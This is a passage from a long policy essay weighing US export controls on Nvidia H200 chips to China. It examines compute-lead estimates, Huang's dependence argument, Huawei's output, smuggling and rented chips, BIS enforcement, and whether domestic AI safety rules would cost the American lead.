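Smith took his compute figures from the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), so their agreement on those figures isn't independent confirmation. Their reasons differ, though, because the institute's paper says little about war and concentrates on what a country can do with more compute. It can train the next generation of models, try out more ideas along the way, support more frontier AI companies and cloud providers, run more copies of its models, and let each copy work longer on a problem. The institute thinks that if companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, a lead in running models could become the key to a lead in making them.

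The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar process in the market, where more chips lead to better products, more revenue and more money for research. It notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training or running the models it released. If these accounts are right, a lead in compute tends to grow, and selling chips to China early reduces that lead more than selling them later.

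All of this assumes that an H200 sold to China adds to Chinese compute rather than replacing a Huawei chip. The institute has a good argument for that. Chinese factories can't meet domestic demand for AI chips, so companies there would buy everything Huawei makes and import H200s as well. Huawei doesn't plan to match the H200 until late 2027. Beijing can also protect its own chipmakers by requiring some buyers to use their chips. The argument would fail if Chinese factories had spare capacity, but they were far from that in 2026.

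The Institute for Progress made a different argument in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026), and it is the closest in this debate to an abundance argument. The institute pointed out that new H200s compete with better chips for the same scarce parts. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while the B200, a Blackwell chip, needs eight of the same kind. If memory is the bottleneck, making 100,000 H200s for China uses 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has more than twice the processing power of an H200, so American buyers lose about 1.7 times as much compute as Chinese buyers gain.

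Supply was tight. The three big memory makers had sold out for 2026, and TSMC said demand for its 3-nanometer production was three times what it could supply. But the argument applies only to newly made chips. Nvidia already had as many as 950,000 H200s in stock, and the institute found only weak public evidence that selling those at current prices would leave American customers short.

Supporters of the controls also disagree about what the rules should protect. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue that current policy focuses too much on keeping Chinese buyers one generation behind, and should protect America's lead in total compute. A lab can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress estimates that a Chinese lab with H200s could match the best American training clusters for about 50 percent more money. Carnegie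 likewise thinks that selling a few hundred thousand chips would matter much less than selling several million.

The Council on Foreign Relations overstates the case when it calls controls on AI chips the only American policy that can slow Chinese AI, because separate controls on chipmaking machines are a large part of why China is short of chips.

Other abundance writers have said less. Yglesias called the first controls reasonable in 2022 but doesn't appear to have published a view on the H200 sales. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein (2025) interviewed Ben Buchanan, the former top AI adviser in Biden's White House. Klein observed that hardly anyone in America seemed to question the goal of reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any mental task a person can) before China, and asked Buchanan why. Later, discussing surveillance and drone warfare, Klein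 said he entirely understood not wanting China "way ahead of us". Someone could agree with that and still favor selling some H200s, so Klein's position on chip sales is unclear. Thompson's is also unclear.

### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Jensen Huang argued for selling advanced chips to China in a long debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the April 2026 episode *Jensen Huang*. Huang runs the company that would sell the chips, so he has an obvious interest. Patel said at the start that he was undecided and was playing devil's advocate.

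By Huang's count, half of the world's AI developers are in China, and they are used to writing for Nvidia's chips. They also produce many of the open models that anyone can download. Huang argues that if Nvidia leaves China, they will tune those models for Huawei's chips. The models will then spread to India, the Middle East and Africa, where customers will buy Huawei's hardware because the models run best on it. He thinks the United States could lose the chip business in much of the world by giving up one market.

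Patel doubted that developers get locked in so firmly. He pointed out that the American AI company Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without preventing strong Chinese competitors. Huang answered that a driver can change car brands overnight, whereas people have kept using x86 and Arm processors for decades because replacing the software written for them is so expensive. This is a good point about ordinary developers, but it applies less to a leading AI lab, which can afford engineers to move its models between chips.

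Patel's main worry was Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic had held it back from the public so that American companies could use it to fix their systems first. Patel thought the American lead in compute had made this head start possible, and that compute would matter after training too, because a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. When he asked about a Chinese lab reaching that level first on Nvidia chips, Huang agreed that it would not be good.

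Huang replied that China already had enough compute because, with its plentiful electricity and empty data centers, it could connect large numbers of older chips. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, found this incoherent. If older chips worked just as well, he asked, why would AI companies pay so much for Nvidia's, and why would China need them? He also noted that Huang had praised the clever algorithms Chinese researchers invented because they were "limited in compute".

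Smith is mostly right, although Huang had a partial answer to the first question. American data centers are short of electricity, so they will pay extra for chips that do more work per watt, while a country with spare power has less need to. But this can't explain why Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. Huang said the chips are easier to program, which would save researchers' time, so the sales would still help Chinese labs. He also didn't say how many chips Huawei had shipped, beyond "millions".

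A more basic problem with the dependence argument is that Americans make it in public, where China's government can hear it. Smith argued that China's leaders are smart enough not to fall for a strategy that Americans have openly described. He also quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, who argued in The Wall Street Journal that China would use Nvidia's chips to train competing models while it built up Huawei, and then drop Nvidia as soon as it could.

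In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the remark reminded Chinese officials of the opium trade and angered them so much that they told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip. A few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

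According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Chinese commentators are also divided over whether China should buy H200s. Some want the chips because they think Chinese AI would otherwise fall behind. Others warn of returning to a dependence that China has only just escaped, and cite the H20 as proof that Washington can withdraw access at any time. So the dependence Huang describes is real. But it gives Washington power only if Washington can threaten to stop the sales, and each time it has stopped them, it has given Beijing another reason to become self-sufficient.

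Huang wants the United States to lead in every part of the AI industry, but that goal doesn't clearly favor selling chips to China either. He complained that controls sacrifice the chip business to protect companies that make models. The Institute for Progress argues that sales would hurt another part of the industry, because Chinese cloud companies with enough H200s would take customers from American ones.

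A related objection is that the controls have helped Chinese AI by forcing it to innovate. Phenomenal World argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek either made the model it released in January 2025 without the forbidden chips, in which case China doesn't need them, or obtained them illegally, in which case the controls don't work. But the controls could slow China without stopping it. DeepSeek could have innovated, obtained some restricted chips and still have done better with more. Patel noted that DeepSeek's founder has called computing power the company's bottleneck. Smith adds that Beijing would hardly keep demanding the controls' removal if they helped China build its own industry.

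Events in 2026 didn't test either side's prediction very well, because too few H200s seem to have reached China to make its developers dependent on them or to transform its AI. Nvidia paused production of H200s for China in March because Beijing hadn't approved the imports, and by November it had stopped shipping them.

### Whether the case depends on superintelligence

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) raises a different objection. It accepts that the controls can slow China but doubts that this is worth much. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at every mental task. If it were only a few years away and needed the best chips, keeping those chips from China might give the United States a permanent advantage. The article argues that this hope lay behind the strictest controls. But it says that making models bigger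 "seems to have hit a wall", that the leading models have become hard to tell apart, and that future progress will come from useful applications. In that case, the controls mostly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors.

Less than two months after the claim that AI had hit a wall, Anthropic announced Mythos. According to Patel's summary of the announcement, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. These are Anthropic's own claims, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports the export controls. Even so, the reported findings are hard to reconcile with a plateau that brings only modest gains on selected tests.

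Rental prices for older chips support the same conclusion. They normally fall as a chip ages, but the Institute for Progress found that the median price of an hour on an H200 rose from about $3.20 at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. The increase shows that useful applications, where Brookings expects progress to come from, also need a lot of compute, though it doesn't show that models were getting smarter.

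Smith's argument also holds without superintelligence. American AI has to be good enough, for long enough, to worry Chinese leaders, and a model that finds flaws in most of the world's software could do that. The stronger part of the Brookings article is its evidence that China can manage without American chips. It says the Chinese company Zhipu used only domestic chips to build GLM-5, a model that codes about as well as American tools. Huang similarly told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos with a "fairly mundane" amount of compute. He gave no figure, but if he is right, the controls can delay a Chinese equivalent, though not for long. Whether a delay is worth the lost sales depends on how governments and companies use the time, and fixing software before a rival can attack it is one of the better uses.

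### Whether a growing lead could provoke China

In 2022, Yglesias warned that if the controls seemed to be working, Xi might be tempted to act rashly before they took full effect. This directly challenges Smith, because the warning depends on how strong China expects to be later rather than how strong it thinks it is today, which is the basis of Smith's reasoning.

Suppose Beijing gives itself a 40 percent chance of winning a war over Taiwan now. If it expects that chance to rise to 60 percent in ten years, it has a reason to wait. If it expects the chance to fall to 20 percent, a leader determined to take the island has a reason to attack soon. Both arguments get stronger as AI becomes more important to war, so Smith can't dismiss the warning by insisting that AI matters.

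Taiwan complicates this further because its chipmaker TSMC has almost 90 percent of the world's capacity for leading-edge chips. A commenter on an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter thought it naive for the United States to pursue an AI race against China while depending on factories a hundred miles from the Chinese coast. Selling Nvidia's chips to China might help a little, because China would then have more to lose from a war that destroyed the factories that make them.

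Smith's essay offers a possible answer, although in a passage about something else. China has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Smith suspects that the prototype is mostly for show. But if Chinese leaders believe in it, they expect to catch up, which gives them a reason to wait. Deterrence would then work best if Beijing is more optimistic about its chip industry than Smith is.

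On balance, the warning counts more against a sudden tightening than against continuing to withhold the H200. Washington had kept chips of that class from China since 2022 without provoking a war, though a few years of peace are only weak evidence that continuing to do so would not provoke one.

### Permits at home and permits for exports

Abundance writers blame permits for shortages of housing and power lines, yet Smith and the Institute for Progress support requiring companies to get permits to sell computer chips. Their position looks inconsistent, but there are several ways to defend it.

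The simplest defense of export controls is that export licenses and housing permits have different purposes. Few people say zoning is meant to make homes scarce, so scarcity counts as a failure. Export controls are meant to make chips scarce in China. Someone can consistently want plenty for Americans and less for a hostile military. This argument works well for sales to China, but less well for the buyers in Malaysia or Brazil who also need licenses because their chips might end up in Chinese hands.

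Another defense, which the Institute for Progress made in March 2026, is that the controls increase supply at home. But this could lead to much more government management than abundance writers usually like. CSIS's *Export Controls* points out that this defense implies Washington should change how Nvidia organizes its production and whom it sells to. That would be planning an industry, and officials would have to know which customers would have bought which chips at what price.

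Abundance writers might also say that they object to permits that let many outsiders delay a project in court, whereas the executive branch decides on export licenses, which is much closer to the strong and capable state that some of them want. That is partly true, but licensing has its own procedural burdens, as Ball described when BIS issued the Diffusion Rule.

Ball is an outside commentator who calls himself a classical liberal. Page (2026) reports in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* that he later advised the White House on emerging technology and took a job at OpenAI in June 2026. In *Diffusion Confusion*, Ball (2025) wrote that under the new rule four departments would have to vote on each large order from most of the world's countries, and that a tie would mean rejection. The rule ran to 168 pages, on top of more than 200 pages from 2024. It also barred a cloud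 company from having more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one of those countries.

Ball's main complaint was that "rules beget more rules". BIS wrote each round of controls to close gaps in the last, and it aimed the Diffusion Rule at purchases through Singapore and rented chips in Southeast Asia. In less than three years, a policy meant for a few military uses had become a plan for the spread of AI worldwide, without a vote in Congress. Ball correctly predicted that more rules would follow, as the remote-access rule did in November 2026.

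Ball also worried that the controls protect an American lead without improving American technology. In the late 18th century, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater and Francis Cabot Lowell carried the knowledge to the United States anyway, and within a few decades American mills equaled British ones. One of Ball's readers answered that China had kept silk-making secret for a thousand years. Both examples are weak evidence about chips, because chipmaking depends on machines that are much harder to copy than early textile machinery.

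Ball was the critic who most clearly disliked the controls on abundance grounds, but he didn't conclude that they should go. American AI companies were short of compute, and he doubted that elected representatives would long tolerate Nvidia selling a million chips to China while those companies waited. He also rejected Huang's argument for dropping the controls, because he thought that relaxing them wouldn't stop China from building its own chip industry and would only help it.

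The simplest policy for an abundance writer would probably be a flat ban on selling China the most powerful chips. A ban leaves officials with few decisions and companies with little paperwork. The case-by-case review that the Trump administration introduced to allow sales is much more like the permits abundance writers complain about. But a ban would still need rules for other countries, or Chinese companies could buy or rent the same chips there.

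### Whether BIS can enforce the rules

Any version of the controls depends on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Abundance writers often say that government lacks the capacity to do its job, so they ought to care about the bureau's condition. Ball called the bureau "perpetually underfunded" but gave no figures. The tasks it has taken on are better evidence of its weakness.

The H200 rule of January 2026 requires an exporter to certify that its sales to China won't leave American customers with fewer chips, and officials have to refuse a license if they think otherwise. But the Institute for Progress found that BIS had published no method for deciding this. The decision depends on information about orders and prices, most of which only Nvidia and its customers have, so the institute wrote a list of questions for BIS to ask them.

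The rule's limit on volume is easier to apply. The institute estimated that the limit would allow between about 787,000 and one million H200s. BIS had approved nearly 880,000 by May, which is within that range and suggests that the limit may have mattered more than officials' judgment of each buyer.

Checking is even harder after the chips have been exported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judged the H200 conditions difficult to audit and enforce. It also described renting chips through the cloud as one of the easiest ways around the controls. Closing that route means checking who the customers are. The November rule leaves much of that checking to suppliers. This saves officials some work but relies on companies that earn money from the sales.

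Prosecutors do catch some smugglers. Schneider recalled in *EMERGENCY POD* that hours before Trump announced the H200 decision, the US attorney in southern Texas put out a press release about Operation Gatekeeper, which had intercepted $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Phenomenal World puts the Chinese black market in restricted chips at $1 billion, so cases like this one probably stop only part of the trade.

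BIS also has little control over its own policy. Huang persuaded Trump in person to drop the ban on the H20. The government takes 25 percent of the price of the H200s it lets Nvidia sell to China, which gives it a financial reason to approve the sales. Some commentators think this charge is illegal. Even the remote-access rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council. A larger staff would help BIS inspect data centers and question exporters, but it couldn't stop a president from changing the policy after talking to a chief executive.

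## How large a lead the chip rules preserve

Smith's argument depends on how large the American compute lead is and how much of it H200 sales would remove. He quoted an Institute for Progress estimate that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted H200 sales would shrink that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The institute made these forecasts in December 2025, and several of its assumptions are now out of date.

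### How the Institute for Progress made its estimate

The institute reused a model from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a paper about a cut-down Blackwell chip called the B30A. The model measures AI chip production in equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. In the model, production of American-designed chips in 2026 is 6.89 million B300-equivalents. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan.

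Nvidia accounts for 4.34 million of them. The institute got that number by assuming the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during the year. It then scaled it up to include chips from Google, Amazon and others, using Nvidia's 63 percent share of TSMC's advanced packaging, a step nearly all AI chips go through. Three-quarters of the total goes to American buyers and the rest to partner countries.

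For China, the institute averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output, 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents, and added 50% for other Chinese chipmakers, for a total of 167,000. Three-quarters of 6.89 million is about 5.17 million, or 31 times the Chinese total.

The H200 study gives a range of 21 to 49 times instead of the single figure of 31, because a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Fewer bits make calculations faster but less exact. A B300 performs about 5,000 trillion operations a second in the 8-bit format, FP8, and three times as many in the 4-bit format, FP4. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion in FP8 and can't calculate in FP4, and the institute assumed that Huawei's chips couldn't either. The lead is 21 times if American companies use FP8, and 49 times if they use FP4 wherever their chips allow it. The lower figure was safer, because industry experts had told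 the institute that nobody was yet training large models in a way that used the full speed of FP4.

The export scenarios start from how much China might spend. In the most cautious one, Chinese buyers spend enough to take 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, matching China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In the baseline, they take 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output. In the most aggressive scenario, they take 45 percent of the whole American industry's output, including chips from Google and Amazon, which usually rent out their chips rather than sell them. Because the H200 is worse value for training than a Blackwell chip, the institute assumed that the same money would buy only 70 percent as much compute. It also assumed that up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies could add to that amount. It calculated each scenario twice, once with chipmakers expanding production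 to fill the Chinese orders and once with total supply fixed.

The resulting lead ranged from 1.3 to 4.0 times in FP8 and from 2.1 to 6.7 times in FP4. The institute's summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure, without explaining the difference. The low end comes from a scenario in which Google and Amazon sell China almost half their chips, which is hard to imagine under any American government.

### Working the ratio

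Suppose American buyers get 100 units of compute in 2026. Without chip sales to China, China gets about 2 units if the American lead is 49 times and about 5 if it is 21 times. With unrestricted sales, China gets about 15 units if the lead is 6.7 times and about 83 if it is 1.2 times.

The last number is only relative, because American buyers may no longer have their original 100 units. If some of the exported chips would otherwise have gone to them, the lead becomes

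(U − dX) / (C + X)

where U and C are American and Chinese compute before the sales, X is the compute exported, and d is the share of it diverted from American buyers. Setting d at zero and at 0.75 reproduces all nine scenarios in the institute's Blackwell study. The 0.75 applies when supply is fixed, because American buyers take three-quarters of the chips and so bear three-quarters of the shortage.

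Strictly, d can exceed 1. It would be about 1.7 if memory were the bottleneck, as in the institute's comparison of H200s with B200s.

The table sets U at 100 and C at 5, so the lead starts at 20-fold. On this scale, one unit equals the FP8 computing power of about 130,000 H200s.

| H200s reaching China | X | Lead if d = 0 | Lead if d = 0.75 | Lead if d = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.4 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
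| 600,000 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| 1 million | 7.7 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| 2 million | 15.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 5.2 million | 40 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

China starts with so little that 600,000 chips nearly halve the ratio even if none are diverted from American buyers. Diversion hardly matters at that volume, but at 5.2 million chips, close to the institute's most aggressive scenario, it can determine which country is ahead. A falling ratio can also make the change seem larger than it is. With 600,000 H200s, China would have almost 10 units instead of 5, and the United States would still have over 90.

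The two ranges that Smith quoted are not quite comparable, because the first assumes no smuggling while the H200 scenarios assume that China also smuggles some Blackwells. In the institute's earlier study, smuggling 4 percent of American production cut the lead from 31 times to between 11 and 12. The same amount is about 5 units here, so the lead would be roughly 10 times before any legal sale. Adding 2 million H200s brings it to 4.0, the institute's FP8 figure for its most cautious scenario. Legal sales on that scale would therefore divide the lead by about 2.5, rather than by the 5 that a reader would infer from the two ranges.

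Two million chips a year is a reasonable guess at unrestricted sales, though the Carnegie Endowment cites the institute's view that China would probably buy more. BIS's January 2026 rule would have allowed no more than about a million. At that volume, the lead would be 7 or 8 times, or about 5 or 6 with the assumed smuggling. So even if Chinese companies had bought every chip the rule allowed, it would have reduced the lead much less than the unrestricted sales in Smith's quotation.

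### What reached China

Chinese customers bought far fewer H200s than Nvidia had aimed to ship. In December 2025 the company told them it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 from stock by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that very few had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

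Sales then picked up. Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2 percent of the company's revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that Nvidia didn't say how much of the $2.4 billion came from H200s. If all of it did, Nvidia sold 44,000 to 60,000 H200s, based on their reported 2025 price of $40,000 to $55,000 each. Sales of that size, shown in the first row of the table, barely change the lead.

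Reuters' sources suggest a similar number. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story published by CNA, says several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Two people told Reuters that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because 600,000 H200s would be worth at least $24 billion. Perhaps they arrived after Kessler's testimony and Nvidia hadn't yet counted them as sales, but nobody has confirmed this. If Beijing let the chips in, they would halve the lead in the table.

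Beijing did more than Washington to limit these sales once BIS had approved them. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each by the time Trump met Xi in Beijing, but the companies held back on guidance from their own government. Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities, since the chips had to pass through the United States for Washington to collect its 25 percent. In July, officials told companies that they might get a limited number of the chips for training, perhaps under 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for running models. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use domestic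 chips was a traitor.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that supported the H200 decision, had expected Beijing to favor its own chipmakers. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argued that the American ban had given China exactly what it wanted. ITIF was right about Beijing's preference, but if Beijing can keep the chips out by itself, it can still favor its own chipmakers after the American ban is lifted, so the argument gives Washington little reason to sell.

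In October 2025 the Institute for Progress thought that Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's chips would probably be short-lived or become narrower, because Huawei couldn't meet demand. It was wrong about the restrictions but right that Chinese companies would still want the chips. By the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

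ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export without a license. If each card had a TPP of 1,600, the institute's figure for the limit on densely built chips, together they would match about 300,000 H200s. The 3 million figure is for orders, not deliveries, and the cards may be weaker than that, but the institute's model does not include them.

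### Huawei's output

China's production seems to have grown faster than the institute expected. According to the same Wall Street Journal report, Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, with about half from its new Ascend 950 series. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives the same target of roughly 750,000 for the main version, the 950PR, and forecasts that even this would fall short of demand.

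Huawei rates the 950PR at 1,000 trillion FP8 operations a second, a fifth of a B300. If all 1.5 million chips were about that fast, they would equal 300,000 B300s, or nearly 6 of the units used here. The institute's assumptions imply about 3 units for Huawei. If other Chinese companies added half as much again, China would make almost 9 units, and the lead without any imports would be between 11 and 12 times instead of 20. On these figures, Huawei narrowed the lead far more than Nvidia's licensed sales did.

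That result is weak evidence. It treats a target as actual output, and SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, still gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Some of Huawei's output may also come from a stockpile. The institute noted in 2025 that every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained a processor made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. American production may also have exceeded the forecast. The institute had assumed that Nvidia's output would grow by 88 percent in 2026, and the company's data-center revenue rose 110 percent in the year to October, though higher prices could explain some of the difference.

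The new chips also weaken the institute's highest estimate, a lead of 49 times. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the 950 series as able to calculate in FP4, at twice its FP8 speed. If half of China's output supported FP4 and used it, the lead would fall to about 33 times.

Huawei has moved its next generation forward as well, so it may match the H200 sooner than the institute expected. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, which would mean early 2027. On paper, the 960 has about the same processing power as the H200, using the institute's H200 figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Tom's Hardware expects the 960 to have only half the H200's power, but its H200 figure is double the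 institute's, probably because it counts sparsity, a shortcut that skips calculations involving zeros.

A Chinese company that can match an old chip's speed may still be unable to make enough chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company had no plan for a full international launch because it couldn't satisfy demand in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind American ones and that he expected manufacturing capacity to be the main constraint through 2028. Their comments support the institute's central claim that an imported H200 adds to China's compute rather than replacing a Chinese chip. They also make Jensen Huang's warning that Huawei will take over foreign markets look premature.

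### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody has a good measure of smuggling. The institute started from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024. It treated them all as H100s, calculated that they made up 4 percent of American production, and applied the same percentage to 2026. That gives 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than all the Chinese chips in its model. But smuggling may not grow as fast as production, because bigger shipments are harder to hide. At the institute's price of about $53,000 for a B300, the 276,000 chips would cost nearly $15 billion, whereas Phenomenal World put the black market at $1 billion. The two figures may cover different periods, but they are far enough apart to make the smuggling assumption one of the weakest in the model.

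The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models. These patterns suggested that the developers had trained the models on restricted Blackwell chips, but they can't show where the chips were. A company could have smuggled them into China or rented them in Malaysia.

Renting may well have been the larger source of compute. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue the following year, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Even the lower figure is more than four times what Nvidia would have earned from a year of licensed Hopper sales to China at its third-quarter rate. That amount would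 buy about 830,000 B300s, or 16 units, roughly as much compute as 2 million H200s. This is one bank's forecast, and not all of the lost revenue would be for chips or for data centers that serve only Chinese customers. Nvidia said that other buyers would take whatever the rule kept it from selling. Still, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that renting was more than marginal.

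The institute's ratio leaves out all of this because it counts chips by the buyer's location. A Blackwell in a Malaysian data center counts toward the quarter that goes to partner countries, even if a Chinese company uses it full-time. Counted by user, the lead in 2026 was probably well below 20 times. Washington does, however, have more power over rented chips than exported ones because it can make the data center end the contract, as it is now trying to do.

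### Why the model gap is much smaller

A country with 10 or 20 times its rival's compute may be only months ahead in AI. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, found that two Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were only 4 to 7 months behind. Its tests covered only cyber tasks, so they don't show how far behind the models are in science or long office projects. The gap may be smaller in ordinary coding, if Brookings was right about GLM-5. It would be larger if the comparison included American models that companies have built but held back from release, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos.

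One reason for the difference is that the compute lead is a lead in new chips. Developers trained the models of 2026 partly on chips they had bought, rented or smuggled in earlier years, when China's position was better. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress forecast a 31-fold American lead in the next year's production, but cited an estimate that the lead in existing AI supercomputers was only fivefold. The research firm Bernstein similarly put China's AI compute in 2025 at 14 percent of America's, a sevenfold American lead. New chips are added to those in use only gradually, and training a model on them then takes months.

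A country doesn't put all its compute into one model. American companies have far more customers to serve, and several are training rival frontier models. They also spend much of their compute on research, and many of the ideas they try presumably fail. A Chinese lab that follows a few months later can skip some of those failures and concentrate on what worked.

Returns to compute also diminish, so each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds roughly the same amount of ability. If the compute used for the best models grows by a factor of g each year, a developer with 1/r as much compute reaches the leader's present level after log r / log g years. If g is 4, a figure chosen only for illustration, a fivefold lead puts the follower about 14 months behind, and a twentyfold lead only about 26 months. If the follower also puts three times as large a share of its compute into its best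 model, the delay from a fivefold lead shrinks to between 4 and 5 months. More efficient training methods would shorten it further.

The compute lead still matters. A test of the best model doesn't measure how many copies a country can run or how long each can work on a problem, and both were among the institute's main reasons for wanting a lead. China could be six months behind on a test and still have to ration use of the model that passed it. High prices for H200 servers in China suggest that its companies are already short of chips for such work.

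### The effect of the controls themselves

The gap between American and Chinese models isn't enough to confirm Smith's premise that China trails mainly because it is short of compute. The United States also had an earlier start, more money for research and many of the most experienced researchers. Controls that did little might leave the same gap as controls that slowed China a lot, if skilled Chinese engineers made up most of the difference.

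A comparison within the institute's own model is the closest thing to an estimate of the controls' effect. If Chinese buyers still had their pre-2022 share of Nvidia's output and could use it to buy good Blackwell chips, the lead in 2026 production would be 3.3 to 4.0 times. With a ban and the assumed smuggling, it would be 11 to 12 times. By this comparison, the ban roughly triples the lead. But the calculation holds Chinese production at 167,000 B300-equivalents in both cases, and without the controls Huawei's output might have been higher or lower. Huawei would have had fewer guaranteed customers and less government money, but it could also have bought better machines and kept using TSMC's factories.

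The estimate also depends on the separate restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory staying in place. The institute forecast that American and partner companies would make 70 times as much high-bandwidth memory as China in 2026. If those restrictions account for most of the lead, selling a limited number of H200s would shrink it less than one would expect from the headline ratios, since China would still be unable to make many chips of its own. If they fail, banning the H200 protects the lead only until Huawei and SMIC can expand.

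The effect is even harder to isolate in 2026. From January, American policy allowed hundreds of thousands of H200s into China, but Beijing kept most of them out. Some of the lead at the end of the year therefore resulted from Beijing's choice. Washington can't count on that choice lasting, because Chinese officials could release the chips in Hong Kong whenever they decided that they needed compute more than they needed to protect Huawei.

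## Whether safety rules at home would cost the American lead

Even if the United States sold China no chips, it could still lose its lead if safety rules slowed American developers but not Chinese ones. The risk depends on what a rule requires. A company can publish a safety plan without stopping work, but waiting for official approval could delay all the work that follows.

### The argument for light rules

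The investor Marc Andreessen, an outside commentator, made the best-known version of the argument. In an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

Two staff members at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, have made a similar argument. Neil Chilson, who heads its AI policy work, and Josh Smith (not Noah Smith), who leads its energy policy work, gave the White House advice for its AI Action Plan in March 2025. In *Comment on Request for Information*, they warned that "if we stumble or slow, China is poised to take the lead" (Chilson and Smith, 2025).

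Chilson and Smith complained that state legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills, and they wanted Congress to override the restrictive ones. They also complained about electricity, because the median environmental impact statement issued in 2024 had taken 2.2 years and new power plants waited too long to connect to the grid. They treat AI rules and slow permits as one problem, much as other abundance writers treat housing and transmission lines. But the two kinds of delay can differ greatly in length, since a 2.2-year review lasts about 27 times as long as a 30-day safety test.

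Chilson makes a fuller case about delay in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, written for his newsletter, Out of Control, with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. They were replying to Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, who had said that the Trump administration might allow the release of advanced models only after they were "proven safe", like drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. Chilson and Thierer think such delays persist because officials get the blame when an approved drug does harm, but not when people die waiting for one that works. They also note that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while AI models often come and go in 10 to 15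 months.

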